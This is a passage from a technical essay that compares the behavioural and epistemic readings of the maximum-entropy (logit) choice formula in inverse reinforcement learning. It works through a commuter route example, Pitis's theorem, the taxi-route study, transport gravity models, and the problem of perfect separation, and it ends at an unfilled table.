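where u is utility and c is a convex function. One interpretation is that people like to randomise, for example because they are unsure of their own tastes and want to protect themselves against the worst case. Another is that people must take care to carry out the choice they intended, and accept some mistakes because avoiding them all would cost too much. The experiments on deliberate randomising that they cite bear on the first interpretation.

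If c(p) is (1/β) p log p, the result is the exponential formula. If the cost were proportional to p² and the average were still 26 minutes, the commuter's probabilities would be 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, which follow the same straight line that the Brier score gave the forecaster. These are so close to the exponential formula's probabilities that the two models would be hard to tell apart in a short record of trips. Closing the 40-minute road would separate them more clearly, because the odds of taking the fastest route over the second fastest would stay at 1.897 under the exponential formula but fall from 1.6 to 1.5 under the p² cost.

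So neither a taste for variety nor the effort of choosing carefully requires the exponential. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, within this class, Luce's condition selects the entropy cost. Anyone who uses the exponential to describe how people choose therefore needs evidence that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu.

### Pitis's theorem

The entropy bonus conflicts with standard expected utility theory, in which a lottery is worth the average of what it might deliver. A commuter who picks a route at random should value the morning at the average of the routes, with nothing added for the randomness. Pitis tries to remove the conflict by separating chance from choice. In his account, the standard rule covers randomness from the environment, such as whether a bridge is open, while the agent's own selection follows different rules. His axioms are:

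- Expected utility: the agent ranks plans by their expected utility, where a plan fixes every action in advance and only the environment is random.
- Dynamic consistency: of two plans with the same first action, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value afterwards.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. The probability of an action also depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
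- Monotonicity: better actions are more likely, and improving an action never makes the menu less valuable.

Pitis also assumes that the agent averages over later situations in the usual way even when they involve further choices. With at least three actions and a discounted future, the axioms for choice hold exactly when there is a positive β such that the agent follows the exponential formula and values each situation at

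V = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(a)).

Q(a) is the immediate reward of action a plus the discounted expected value of what comes next. V equals the average of Q under the formula plus the entropy divided by β, so Pitis derives the bonus from the axioms rather than assuming it.

The derivation relies mostly on the second half of the independence axiom, which links how often people choose each option to what the options are worth. Luce's condition concerns only the frequencies. Pitis shows that removing an action chosen with probability p must reduce the value of the menu by −(1/β) log(1 − p). For the commuter, closing the 40-minute road would be as bad as adding 2.6 minutes to every trip. Pitis calls the axiom a strong assumption.

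Pitis writes that Luce wanted to model human choice, but he himself uses the axioms "prescriptively to constrain what an agent should do". Someone building an artificial agent might want the odds between two actions to stay the same when a third becomes available. That doesn't mean commuters behave this way, so an observer who cites the theorem to justify inferring a commuter's reward still has to show that the commuter satisfies the axioms.

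Even as advice, the theorem depends on the agent valuing choice for its own sake. Pitis assumes this and says the axioms do not explain it. He also proves that the reward an agent collects, excluding the bonus, never falls as β rises. An agent that cared only about reward would therefore have no reason to prefer a lower β.

### What a second equally good road is worth

If two roads both have value Q, the equation for V gives Q + (ln 2)/β. Adding an equally good second road therefore raises the value by (ln 2)/β, which for this commuter is as good as cutting 10.8 minutes from every trip. This affects behaviour whenever people choose in stages, because the value of a later menu influences the earlier choice. If one side of a fork leads to a single 20-minute road and the other to two 30-minute roads, the formula predicts that the commuter will choose the side with the slower roads 51 percent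 of the time.

The effect grows with each fork. Ten two-way forks in a row make 1,024 equally long paths, which without discounting are together worth 108 minutes more than a single road of the same length. When Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's method favours a branch with more paths, that can be read as only a forecast. On the behavioural reading, the commuter actually goes out of their way to reach a place with more turnings.

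A second road is worth having because the first might flood, or because the commuter might learn something on the way that makes the other better. Pitis appeals to this ability to adapt. If independent shocks from a Gumbel distribution change each road's payoff daily, and the commuter sees them before choosing, the same formula follows and (ln 2)/β is the average gain from having a second road. This gain depends on the shocks being independent, so it is much smaller if the two roads flood together. If Q already includes the effects of floods and traffic, adding the (ln 2)/β bonus counts them twice.

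The bonus is harder to believe when the randomness comes from mistakes. With only the 20- and 30-minute roads open, the formula's average trip takes 23.5 minutes. Opening the 40-minute road raises the average to 26, because the commuter sometimes takes it, yet V improves by 2.6 minutes. The bonus is also larger for lower values of β, so by this measure the people who are worst at picking the better road would benefit most from having more roads.

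Ortega and Braun's version gives a different answer. If the habits are equally strong, adding a second equally good road changes nothing, and adding a worse road makes the commuter worse off because avoiding it takes effort. The table expresses the value of several sets of roads as the length of an equally good single-road trip.

| Roads open | Average trip under the formula | Equivalent trip with an entropy bonus | Equivalent trip with a cost of leaving equal habits |
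|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20, 20 | 20 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 30, 30 | 30 | 19.2 | 30 |
| 20, 30 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 24.2 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 26 | 10.8 | 27.9 |

For any one set of roads, both versions give the same choice probabilities, so, as Fudenberg and colleagues say, one-off choices cannot reveal whether somebody prefers larger menus. To find out, an observer would have to watch people choose between menus, such as neighbourhoods with different roads. *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) builds a family of models for such cases. In the standard model, which most applied work uses, people always want more options. In others, they prefer to drop any option whose value is below some threshold.

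To the commuter, a second copy of the same road seems worth far less than (ln 2)/β. The exponential formula might still describe single choices well. But an observer who fits the standard sequential model also assumes that people value extra options this highly, and will misread the rewards of someone who doesn't.

### Duplicated options

The best-known objection to Luce's condition is about options that are nearly the same. Matějka and McKay retell a version that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. A traveller takes a bus or a train with equal probability. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour, which the traveller doesn't care about. Luce's condition implies a probability of one third for each vehicle, so adding the second bus lowers the train's probability from one half to one third. It would be more natural for the train to keep its half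 and the two buses to share the other.

In Pitis's modern version, a language model picks one of eleven equally good responses. Ten are paraphrases of each other and one says something different. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 percent. Pitis also cites Xu and colleagues (2023), who found that reward models that learn from people's comparisons and assume Luce's condition systematically misrank responses when one kind has many near-duplicates among the candidates.

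The bus and paraphrase examples show what the condition implies, but they are not experiments, so readers have to judge whether anyone would behave that way. In the commuter example, suppose the city opens a street parallel to the start of the 20-minute route, creating a second 20-minute route. If β and the reward weights stay the same, the formula predicts that the share of trips on the fast routes will rise from 55 to 71 percent and the average trip will fall from 26 minutes to 23.9. The commuter who follows the weather rule would save no time.

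On the epistemic reading, the observer could decide to count the two streets as one route, but on the behavioural reading the right count depends on whether the commuter treats them as one, which the observer can misjudge.

The usual reply is the nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. The chooser first picks a group of similar options and then an option within the group. In Pitis's description, the probability of a group is proportional to exp(μ·V), where V is the value of the group's menu, calculated with a separate rationality parameter, β₁. If β₁ equals μ, the model reduces to the ordinary formula. If β₁ is larger, similar options take probability mainly from one another. With μ = 0.064 and the two fast streets in one group, raising β₁ from μ to 2μ reduces their combined share from 71 to 64 percent, and making β₁ very large brings it back to 55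 percent.

Nesting keeps Luce's condition inside each group and drops it between groups, but somebody has to choose the groups and estimate an extra parameter for each. Choosing groups is harder for routes than for the bus and the train, because two routes can share a bridge and then separate, and each may share another stretch with a third route. Pitis suggests a more direct test of whether the odds between two options change when others are added or removed.

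Rational inattention can handle duplicates without grouping the options. Matějka and McKay show that if the chooser knows beforehand that two options have the same payoff, adding the second doesn't change the total probability of choosing one or the other. But the plain formula no longer applies, because the options don't all look alike beforehand and the weights P⁰(a) have to adjust.

The theory also allows a new option to make an old one more popular, which Luce's condition rules out. Suppose the main road always takes 30 minutes and a shortcut is usually blocked, so the commuter never checks it. Then a ferry opens that is very fast on days when the shortcut is blocked and useless on the others. Checking the shortcut is now worthwhile, and on some of the days when it is open, the commuter discovers this and takes it.

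### A cost for being undecided

Every version in which entropy is part of the chooser's problem assumes that choosing at random carries no penalty, or is even pleasant. Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026) question this in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*. Policy compression is a theory in which remembering what to do in each situation takes effort, measured by the mutual information between situations and actions. This is the overall entropy of the actions minus the entropy that remains once the situation is known.

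Under this measure, the weather rule requires 0.611 nats, since the commuter must remember which route goes with which weather. Ignoring the weather and picking a route at random with the formula's probabilities requires zero nats, as does taking the same route every day. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues find it odd that the last two are equally easy, because storing one action ought to take less memory than storing probabilities for several.

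They therefore add η times the remaining entropy to the cost, with η between 0 and 1. The random commuter's cost is now 0.975η nats. If η is above about 0.63, this exceeds the cost of the weather rule, so following a fixed rule becomes easier than choosing at random.

Garrido-Pérez and colleagues draw their evidence from reaction times. In earlier experiments where people learned which actions were rewarded in which situations, responses took longer when the person's choice was more uncertain, even after allowing for how far it departed from their usual behaviour. Choices between options of similar value also tend to be slow. If slowness reflects mental work, uncertain choices seem to take more effort. But the difficulty of seeing which of two similar options is better may cause both the delay and the uncertainty. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that reaction time is only a proxy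 for mental effort, and they do not fit their model to new data.

The revised theory keeps the exponential and multiplies the exponent by 1/(1 − η). Suppose the three travel times swap between routes from day to day, so that the commuter has no favourite route overall. An η of 0.5 then changes the probabilities for the fastest, middle and slowest routes from 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154 to 0.738, 0.205 and 0.057. An observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish this commuter from one with twice the β and no aversion to being undecided. As η approaches 1, the commuter almost always takes the fastest route.

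## Why fitting the formula invites confusion between the readings

Under either derivation, the observer has to estimate θ from data. An observer who thinks the commuter randomises would probably use maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. An observer who follows Jaynes would find the multiplier that makes the model's average 26 minutes. Both get −0.064 per minute, so they cannot tell from the number which of them is right about the commuter.

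### Two methods, one estimate

Under the formula, the log probability of a trip on route a is θ f(a) − log Z. Its average over the observed trips, the average log-likelihood, is

ℓ(θ) = θF − log Z,

where F is the observed average of 26 minutes. The slope of log Z is the model's own average, Σ p(a) f(a), so

dℓ/dθ = F − Σ p(a) f(a).

The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore the observed average travel time minus the model's average. It is zero only where the two averages agree, which is the constraint in Jaynes's derivation. The second derivative is minus the variance of travel time under the model, so the log-likelihood has a single peak. With several features, the same equation holds for each feature.

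| θ per minute | Model's average (minutes) | Observed minus model's average | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | −4.00 | −1.099 |
| −0.030 | 28.03 | −2.03 | −1.008 |
| −0.064 | 26.00 | 0 | −0.975 |
| −0.100 | 24.25 | 1.75 | −1.008 |

The two methods agree because they choose θ by solving the same problem. For any θ, the largest value that Jaynes's expression L can reach is log Z − θF, and the right multiplier is the one that minimises this value. Since log Z − θF equals −ℓ(θ), minimising it maximises the likelihood. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same method to choices made in stages. They first introduce θ as penalty weights that enforce the match between averages, and later interpret it as the parameters of a reward function.

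The likelihood, like the log loss in the forecasting game, depends only on the average of the trips. Two commuters with the same average over ten days would therefore get the same θ and the same likelihood, even if one took the middle route six times and the other never took it.

The two methods also agree when the observer allows for error in the average. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire for the case where the observer knows the average only to within some margin. Maximising entropy within that margin gives the same answer as maximising the likelihood with a penalty on the absolute size of θ. If the commuter's average could be off by a minute either way, the maximum-entropy distribution averages 27 minutes and θ shrinks to −0.047. The observer gets this value by allowing for a rough measurement, but a statistician would get the same value from a suitable prior belief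 about the commuter, namely that θ is small.

### From uncertainty to noisy drivers

Ziebart and colleagues used this equivalence in the 2008 paper that brought maximum entropy to inverse reinforcement learning. They chose the distribution by Jaynes's principle, then fitted the weights by maximising the likelihood of the drivers' paths.

The word "preference" changes meaning in "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Just before the formula, the paper warns that a badly chosen distribution may "exhibit a preference" for some paths even though the features do not justify it. Here the word means only that the distribution gives one path more probability than another. The phrase "exponentially more preferred", a few lines later, could still describe the distribution, but the rewards are supposed to be the driver's, so a reader will naturally take the preference to be the driver's as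 well.

Their introduction also recommends the method because demonstrated behaviour is noisy and imperfect, and calls it a principled way of dealing with "this uncertainty". But the noise and imperfection are in the drivers' behaviour, while the uncertainty is the observer's. Noisy driving makes an observer uncertain, but an observer can be just as uncertain about a driver who never makes a mistake.

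The method's purpose makes the two readings easier to confuse. In imitation learning, a machine is supposed to act as the demonstrator did, and it can use the fitted probabilities as its policy, or rule for choosing actions. A machine that follows this policy really does randomise, and the guarantee of equal expected reward applies to the machine, not the demonstrator.

In a follow-up paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues write that a person may act on information that the learner cannot observe, or may be "intrinsically random" in how they choose. They also qualify an earlier remark about suboptimal behaviour, adding that such behaviour may come from the person's imperfection or from unobserved parts of the reward. But they apply the same formula in either case, so fitting it does not reveal which cause produced the behaviour.

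### What the taxi study measured

Ziebart and colleagues divided their GPS traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving the models each trip's origin and destination.

The maximum-entropy model had four competitors. The first always predicted the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, looked for costs that made the driver's path beat the alternatives by a clear margin, and gave no probabilities. The third, the "action" model, applied the exponential at every junction. The fourth took the costs that the action model learned and predicted the lowest-cost path.

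| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted | Average log probability of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest path under the action model's costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

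The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and its advantage was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Every model that learned its costs from the drivers beat the fastest-route rule, which is good evidence that something besides expected travel time affects the drivers' routes. Most of the improvement came from learning the costs. The last two rows use different versions of the exponential but differ by only about one percentage point of distance.

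The two columns of percentages depend only on each model's most likely path. Under the maximum-entropy model, this is the path with the highest reward, and it stays the same if all the weights are multiplied by ten. A model in which drivers always take the best path under those weights would make the same predictions and get the same two scores. For the commuter, with any negative θ, the model predicts the 20-minute route, which is correct on the 70 percent of days that are dry.

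The last column does depend on how the probability is spread. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave the drivers' actual paths a typical probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action model. But for a given origin and destination, the average score again depends only on the feature averages, so drivers with fixed rules could score the same as drivers who randomised. Since the study fits one reward to all 25 drivers, differences between drivers could also explain some of the spread.

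The follow-up paper contains better evidence about the source of the apparent noise. Ziebart and colleagues report that, with the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion added, the model predicted 82.6 percent of route distance and matched 61.0 percent of trips. The comparison with the earlier figures may not be exact, but the test trips were probably about equally hard, because the fastest-route rule scores almost the same in both sets of results (72.5 and 44.0 percent in the later one). If drivers randomised in the same proportions whatever the conditions, knowing the traffic would not help predict their routes. So at least part of what looked like noise in 2008 was probably a response to things the first model had left out, as the weather is in the commuter example.

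### How later texts explain the entropy

In their introduction, Gleave and Toyer use entropy to describe the person's randomness. They assume the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus that "rewards randomising between actions", which lets them treat suboptimal actions as "random mistakes". These are two different theories of behaviour, since someone rewarded for randomising isn't making a mistake by doing it. Two pages later, entropy measures the observer's uncertainty, and the observer should choose the "most uncertain" distribution that fits the data because it has the smallest worst-case log loss.

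*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the method "handles expert suboptimality" and that the distribution with the highest entropy is "the most correct". But an observer's forecast can be the most cautious one that fits the averages and still be wrong about the expert. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) stays closer to Jaynes when it calls the chosen policy "the least biased explanation of the data". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead models the demonstrators as themselves acting according to the formula, each with a separate β for how far they fall short of the best behaviour, and describes this as the usual maximum-entropy viewpoint.

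The introduction quoted *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* for switching between the two readings in consecutive sentences. One of those sentences also makes the switch within itself, explaining "making no other assumptions" as "being as random as possible otherwise". The paper's experiment makes the behavioural reading true by construction, because it tests the algorithm on paths drawn from the maximum-entropy policy itself. There are ten paths for each of two simulated experts in a grid world, one who likes grass and one who likes rocks. Good results there don't show how the algorithm would do with people who follow rules.

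The reading matters more when somebody samples from the fitted model. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to generate artificial payment fraud for training fraud detectors. It introduces maximum entropy as a way to account for "variability in expert behavior", where the experts are fraudsters. If the model of the commuter generated artificial trips, 29 percent would be on a route that the commuter never takes. He and colleagues reduce this risk by including the payment system's response to the previous attempt. One feature records whether a fraudster switched cards but kept the same device after a rejection. A fraudster who always does this after a rejection and never otherwise would look random to a model that ignored the responses.

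Some texts attribute the entropy to the reward instead of the behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) describes the method as finding a "most non-committal reward function". But the non-committal choice is among distributions over paths. A reward function has no entropy because it is not a probability distribution. Once the commuter's average is known to be 26 minutes, only θ = −0.064 matches it, so the observer has no choice of reward left to make.

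Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) go further in their textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, writing that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning "aims to find a distribution over reward functions". But their derivation maximises the entropy of a distribution over trajectories and ends with a single set of reward weights, fitted by maximum likelihood. Gleave and Toyer name a different method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, as the one that infers a distribution over rewards.

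For the commuter, the two kinds of distribution give very different predictions. Suppose the observer is unsure of the reward weight for travel time and assumes that the commuter always takes the best route. If the weight is negative, the 20-minute route is best, and if it is positive, the 40-minute route is. The middle route can only tie for best, when the weight is exactly zero, so without such ties no distribution over these rewards could give it the formula's probability of 0.292. A footnote in the textbook joins the two readings with an "or" when it says that maximum entropy means remaining as non-committal or "random" as possible.

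### The same equivalence in transport planning

Transport planners had met this problem decades earlier. Their main tool around 1970 was the gravity model, which uses the sizes of two zones in a city and the cost of travelling between them to predict how many people make the trip. The model began as an analogy with Newton's law of gravitation. *Entropy in Urban and Regional Modelling* (Wilson, 1970) replaced that analogy with one to statistical mechanics, the field from which Jaynes's principle also came.

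*Destination Choice Game* (2018) reproduces the derivation. If Tᵢⱼ is the number of trips from zone i to zone j and T is the total, the number of ways to assign individual trips to a given table of flows is T! / Π Tᵢⱼ!. Wilson chooses the table with the most arrangements, subject to the known numbers of trips leaving each zone (Oᵢ) and arriving at each zone (Dⱼ), and to a known total travel cost C. The result is

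Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ Oᵢ bⱼ Dⱼ exp(−λ cᵢⱼ),

where cᵢⱼ is the cost of one trip, and aᵢ and bⱼ are factors that make the totals come out right. The multiplier λ plays the part of −θ. The calculation is like counting the commuter's diaries, and needs no assumption about how anyone chooses a destination.

In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden recalls that he thought the gravity model was too coarse to predict how people choose between means of transport. He also disliked that it was "nonbehavioral", which made it a poor fit for people trained in economic theory. He instead assumed that travellers maximise utility, and arrived at the multinomial logit.

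Anas (1983), in *Discrete choice theory, information theory and the multinomial logit and gravity models*, proved that the two approaches are identical in that both yield the logit model, with the same estimates. Wilson's model with fixed totals for both origins and destinations is a logit model of the joint choice of origin and destination. Researchers had already noticed the similarity, but Anas says they underestimated it.

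The equivalence made it easy to give the entropy model a behavioural interpretation. *Estimating Multiattribute Spatial Choice Models* reports that the utility and entropy models are formally identical, then describes the exponent as a scale from indifference to strict utility maximisation, with real people somewhere in between. That interpretation depends on the theory of choice and does not follow from Anas's proof about estimation. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025), a study of rail passengers in Tokyo, also presents both readings. The question in its title is about how rational the passengers are, but its appendix derives the formula as the "least biased" distribution and shows that the multiplier equals the maximum-likelihood estimate.

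McFadden (1976) remarks in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that researchers can use or misuse the logit model without referring to a theory of choice. It is then an ordinary statistical model, to be judged by how well it fits.

### Do equal estimates make the theories one?

Different assumptions lead to the same number in many statistical problems. The average of ten measurements minimises the sum of squared errors, and it is also the maximum-likelihood estimate if the errors follow a bell curve. Someone can report the average without claiming that the errors follow a bell curve, and the arithmetic is still correct even if the errors turn out not to.

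Anas's result is about estimates from the same data. The two theories can give different predictions when conditions change, which is usually when planners need a model. Suppose the commuter's 40-minute route closes. If θ measures how travel time affects the commuter's choices, it should stay at −0.064, which gives the 20-minute route the 65.5 percent of trips worked out earlier. If θ is only a multiplier that enforced an average of 26 minutes, the derivation gives no reason for it to stay the same. The observer needs a new average, because keeping the old one would give the 20-minute route only 40 percent of trips, with a θ of +0.041, as if the commuter preferred longer trips.

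Wilson's planner has the same problem with a new bridge and must decide whether to hold λ or the total travel cost C fixed. *Destination Choice Game* objects that the entropy model takes the total cost as an input and doesn't describe how individuals decide. Planners who keep λ fixed because they think it measures how much travellers dislike cost are therefore using a behavioural theory, even if they derived their model from entropy.

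### A test that separates the readings

Ordinary trip records can also separate the readings, provided the observer looks at more than the average. Suppose the weather rule produces 70, 0 and 30 trips on the three routes in 100 days. The formula predicts 55.4, 29.2 and 15.4. The usual measure of the gap is Pearson's chi-square statistic, which takes the squared difference between the observed and predicted number for each route, divides it by the predicted number and adds up the results:

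(14.6² / 55.4) + (29.2² / 29.2) + (14.6² / 15.4) ≈ 3.8 + 29.2 + 13.8 ≈ 47.

With three routes and one fitted weight, the test has one degree of freedom, because only the middle route's share can differ from the model's prediction while the average stays at 26. If the commuter chose independently each day with the formula's probabilities, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. The chance of no middle-route trips in 100 days would be about one in a million billion. In ten days it would be about 3 percent, so the original record was too short to settle whether the commuter chose this way.

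The behavioural reading therefore fails for this commuter. But passing the test would not have proved that reading, because the second commuter in the introduction, whose fixed rule happens to match the formula's shares, would pass.

Somebody who still believes in the behavioural reading could explain the missing trips by supposing that the middle route is closed. The algorithm in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* makes this kind of inference, marking an unvisited place as forbidden if removing it from the available options makes the observed behaviour sufficiently more likely. Removing the middle route raises the log-likelihood of the commuter's 100 trips by 36, so the algorithm would probably mark the road as closed when the commuter just has no use for it. In the paper's grid-world experiment, the algorithm correctly found the water that neither expert could enter, but it also marked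 several ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had visited them.

On the epistemic reading, a chi-square of 47 means that the average was not the only relevant constraint. Jaynes interpreted Rudolf Wolf's dice throws this way in the late 1970s. Wolf, a Swiss astronomer, had thrown a die 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and recorded an average of 3.598, compared with the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The counts for the six faces give a chi-square of 271 against equal probabilities, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

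Jaynes asked what physical defects would produce such counts, rather than concluding that maximum entropy had failed. He proposed two. The hollows cut for the spots make the six the lightest face, so higher numbers come up more often. The die also seemed slightly too long in the direction of the three and the four, which makes those faces come up less often. Adding one constraint for each defect reduces the chi-square to 9.4. With three degrees of freedom, this is still a little above the 5 percent threshold of 7.8, but nearly all of the discrepancy is gone.

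### Can the epistemic reading ever fail?

If a bad fit always means that a constraint is missing, the epistemic reading may seem impossible to refute. *Efficiency and the logit model* (1998), which compares several derivations of the formula, requires that observations be able to test and refute a model's basic assumptions. Jaynes's principle does not meet that standard, because it specifies which probabilities to assign given certain information, and the commuter's trips can no more refute that than they can refute Bayes's rule.

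But anyone who uses the principle to predict frequencies also assumes that no constraint is missing, and the trips can show that this assumption is false. An observer who tells a planner to expect about 29 middle-route trips in the next 100 days is claiming that the average captures everything that matters about the commuter's choices. The record of 70, 0 and 30 shows that it doesn't. The record doesn't refute an observer who makes no such claim, but that observer can tell the planner little about the commuter.

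The reply that a constraint is missing is therefore only as good as the constraint the observer proposes. Jaynes's two defects were physical properties that somebody could have checked by measuring the die. His explanation could also have failed, because two constraints cannot fit every possible set of counts for six faces. With three routes, constraining the middle route's share to zero reproduces the 70, 0 and 30 trips exactly, but the same constraint with a different number would have fitted any other record just as well, and it doesn't explain anything.

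Separating the days by weather is a better proposal. The commuter averages 20 minutes on dry days and 40 on wet ones. The only probabilities that match both averages put every dry-day trip on the fast route and every wet-day trip on the sheltered one. The observer can check this prediction against next month's trips, and a single wet morning on the fast route would contradict it.

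## Fitting the formula to a person who never randomises

Once the observer sorts the days by weather, the commuter's probabilities are all zero or one. The formula cannot give either number with finite weights, because an exponential is always positive. It can only approach both as the weights grow.

On dry days the commuter averages 20 minutes, the lowest average the three routes allow. The table shows what happens as the observer makes θ more negative to match that average.

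| θ per minute | Model's average on dry days (minutes) | Probability of the 20-minute route | Log-likelihood per dry trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.064 | 26.00 | 0.554 | −0.591 |
| −0.2 | 21.49 | 0.867 | −0.143 |
| −0.5 | 20.07 | 0.9933 | −0.007 |
| −1 | 20.0005 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

Each decrease in θ brings the model's average closer to 20 minutes, but no finite value reaches it, so θ goes to minus infinity. On wet days the average is 40 minutes, the highest possible, so θ goes to plus infinity, as if the commuter strongly preferred long trips in the rain.

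A more sensible observer would add a feature for getting wet, equal to 1 for the 20- and 30-minute routes on wet days and 0 otherwise. Suppose each minute of travel lowers the reward by one unit and getting wet lowers it by c units. The 20-minute route is then best on dry days, and the sheltered route is best on wet days if c is more than 20. One reward fits all ten trips, but its size still grows without limit, because raising β always brings the probabilities of the chosen routes closer to one.

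The trips do not determine c either. The model gives the commuter's actual route a probability of at least 99.3 percent every day both with c = 60 and β = 0.5 and with c = 21 and β = 5. The observer has learned only that the commuter prefers shorter trips and values staying dry at more than 20 minutes. To learn more, the observer would have to see the commuter choose between different options. If roadworks added 15 minutes to the sheltered route and the commuter then chose to get wet on the fast one, c would have to lie between 20 and 35.

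### When finite weights exist

The general condition concerns the convex hull of the options' features, which is the smallest region that contains all of them and the line segment between any two of its points. With travel time as the only feature, the hull is the interval from 20 to 40 minutes. With two features, it is usually a polygon. A feature average always lies in the hull because it is a mixture of the options' features.

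Finite weights exist if and only if the average lies in the hull's relative interior, or the hull without its boundary. The word "relative" allows for flat hulls. For example, the relative interior of a line segment in a plane is everything except its two ends. *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) credits this criterion to the statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen.

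If the average is on the boundary, some weighted sum of the features is as high as possible in every observed choice and lower for at least one unchosen option. Adding more of that sum to the exponent always makes the observed choices more probable. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) describes all the directions in which the likelihood keeps rising. For the commuter, the directions that lead to a perfect fit are the rewards that penalise travel time and have a c above 20. If the average is inside the hull, no such direction exists, because increasing the weights in any direction eventually makes some of the observed choices less probable.

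This is why the observer could fit a finite θ, −0.064, only before noticing the rain. An average of 26 minutes is well inside the interval from 20 to 40. An observer who sees the weather has to match two averages, 26 minutes and no wet trips. With three rainy days in ten, nobody who stays dry can average less than 26 minutes, so this pair is at a corner of the hull, and no finite parameters can match it.

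The probabilities are well defined even at the corner. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, prove that the model's distributions converge to the maximum-entropy distribution even if no finite weights produce it. *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011) describes how to fit the model in this case. The observer finds the part of the boundary that contains the average, drops the options that are not on it and fits the rest. In the earlier example where the observer also matched the average of the squared travel times, the observer drops the middle route, and a θ of −0.042 per minute gives the other two their shares of 0.7 and 0.3. When the observer sees the weather, only one route is left for each kind of day, so there is nothing to fit.

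This matters little on the epistemic reading, because the observer wanted a forecast and used θ to get one. It is a problem for an observer who wanted to infer the commuter's reward from θ.

### Perfect separation

Statisticians call the two-option version of this problem perfect separation. With two options, the formula becomes logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. If some weighted sum separates the yeses from the noes without error, the estimated weights grow without limit. This happens for a commuter with only the 20- and 40-minute routes, because whether it rains perfectly separates the trips by route.

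In many applications, separation occurs because the sample is small, and a longer record would include an exception that makes the estimates finite. But if the person chooses deterministically and the observer has measured everything relevant, a longer record doesn't help. The observer should then expect separation, and a finite estimate would mean that the model had missed something.

The problem is easy to overlook because software usually reports a number anyway. Suppose a simple algorithm fits the reward difference between two options to a person who always picks the first. It starts at zero and at each step adds the slope of the average log-likelihood to its estimate. The estimate is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million, so the reported value depends on when the algorithm stops. The fitting method can also keep weights small without an explicit limit, and Ziebart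 and colleagues mention that the algorithm they used for the taxi drivers does this.

### Allowing some slack

The usual remedy is to require only an approximate match between the model's averages and the person's. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues assume that every action has a positive probability, and suggest letting the averages differ by a small ε when this assumption fails.

Dudík and colleagues studied this kind of slack because they wanted to map where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. With enough features, a model that matched every average exactly would predict a species only in conditions where someone had already seen it.

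Like the one-minute margin in the previous section, this slack acts as a penalty on the size of θ. If the model's average may be up to ε above or below the observed one, the derivation needs two multipliers, one for each limit, and neither can be negative. Only one limit can bind at a time, so θ is either the first multiplier or minus the second, and the slack contributes ε|θ|. The observer therefore maximises

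ℓ(θ) − ε|θ|,

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood. Statisticians call the second term an l1 penalty. The weight stops growing when a further increase would add less to ℓ than to the penalty.

For a person who always picks the first of two options, let d be the difference between the options' exponents. This is the reward difference if β is 1. The slope of the log-likelihood is 1/(1 + exp(d)), the probability of the option that the person never picks. Setting this equal to ε gives

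d = log((1 − ε)/ε).

With ε = 0.05 the reward difference is 2.94, and with ε = 0.01 it is 4.60. The person behaved identically in both cases.

On the epistemic reading, ε is the observer's tolerance. An observer who has seen ten identical choices may not want to give an eleventh probability 1, since the log loss would be infinite if the person chose differently. On the behavioural reading, the penalty is a prior about people. Dudík and colleagues note that it corresponds to a Laplace prior, which makes a weight exponentially less probable as its size increases. An observer who adopts it assumes, before seeing any choices, that people are probably quite noisy.

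These two ways of thinking about ε lead to different values. Dudík and colleagues set the slack ε from sampling error, so that the true average is very likely to be within ε of the observed one. For one feature between 0 and 1 and 95 percent confidence, this gives ε = √(log 40 / (2n)) for n choices. If the prior instead stays fixed while the record grows, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/n. The table starts this second method at ε = 0.05 for ten choices.

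| Identical choices | ε from sampling error | Reward difference | ε from a fixed prior | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
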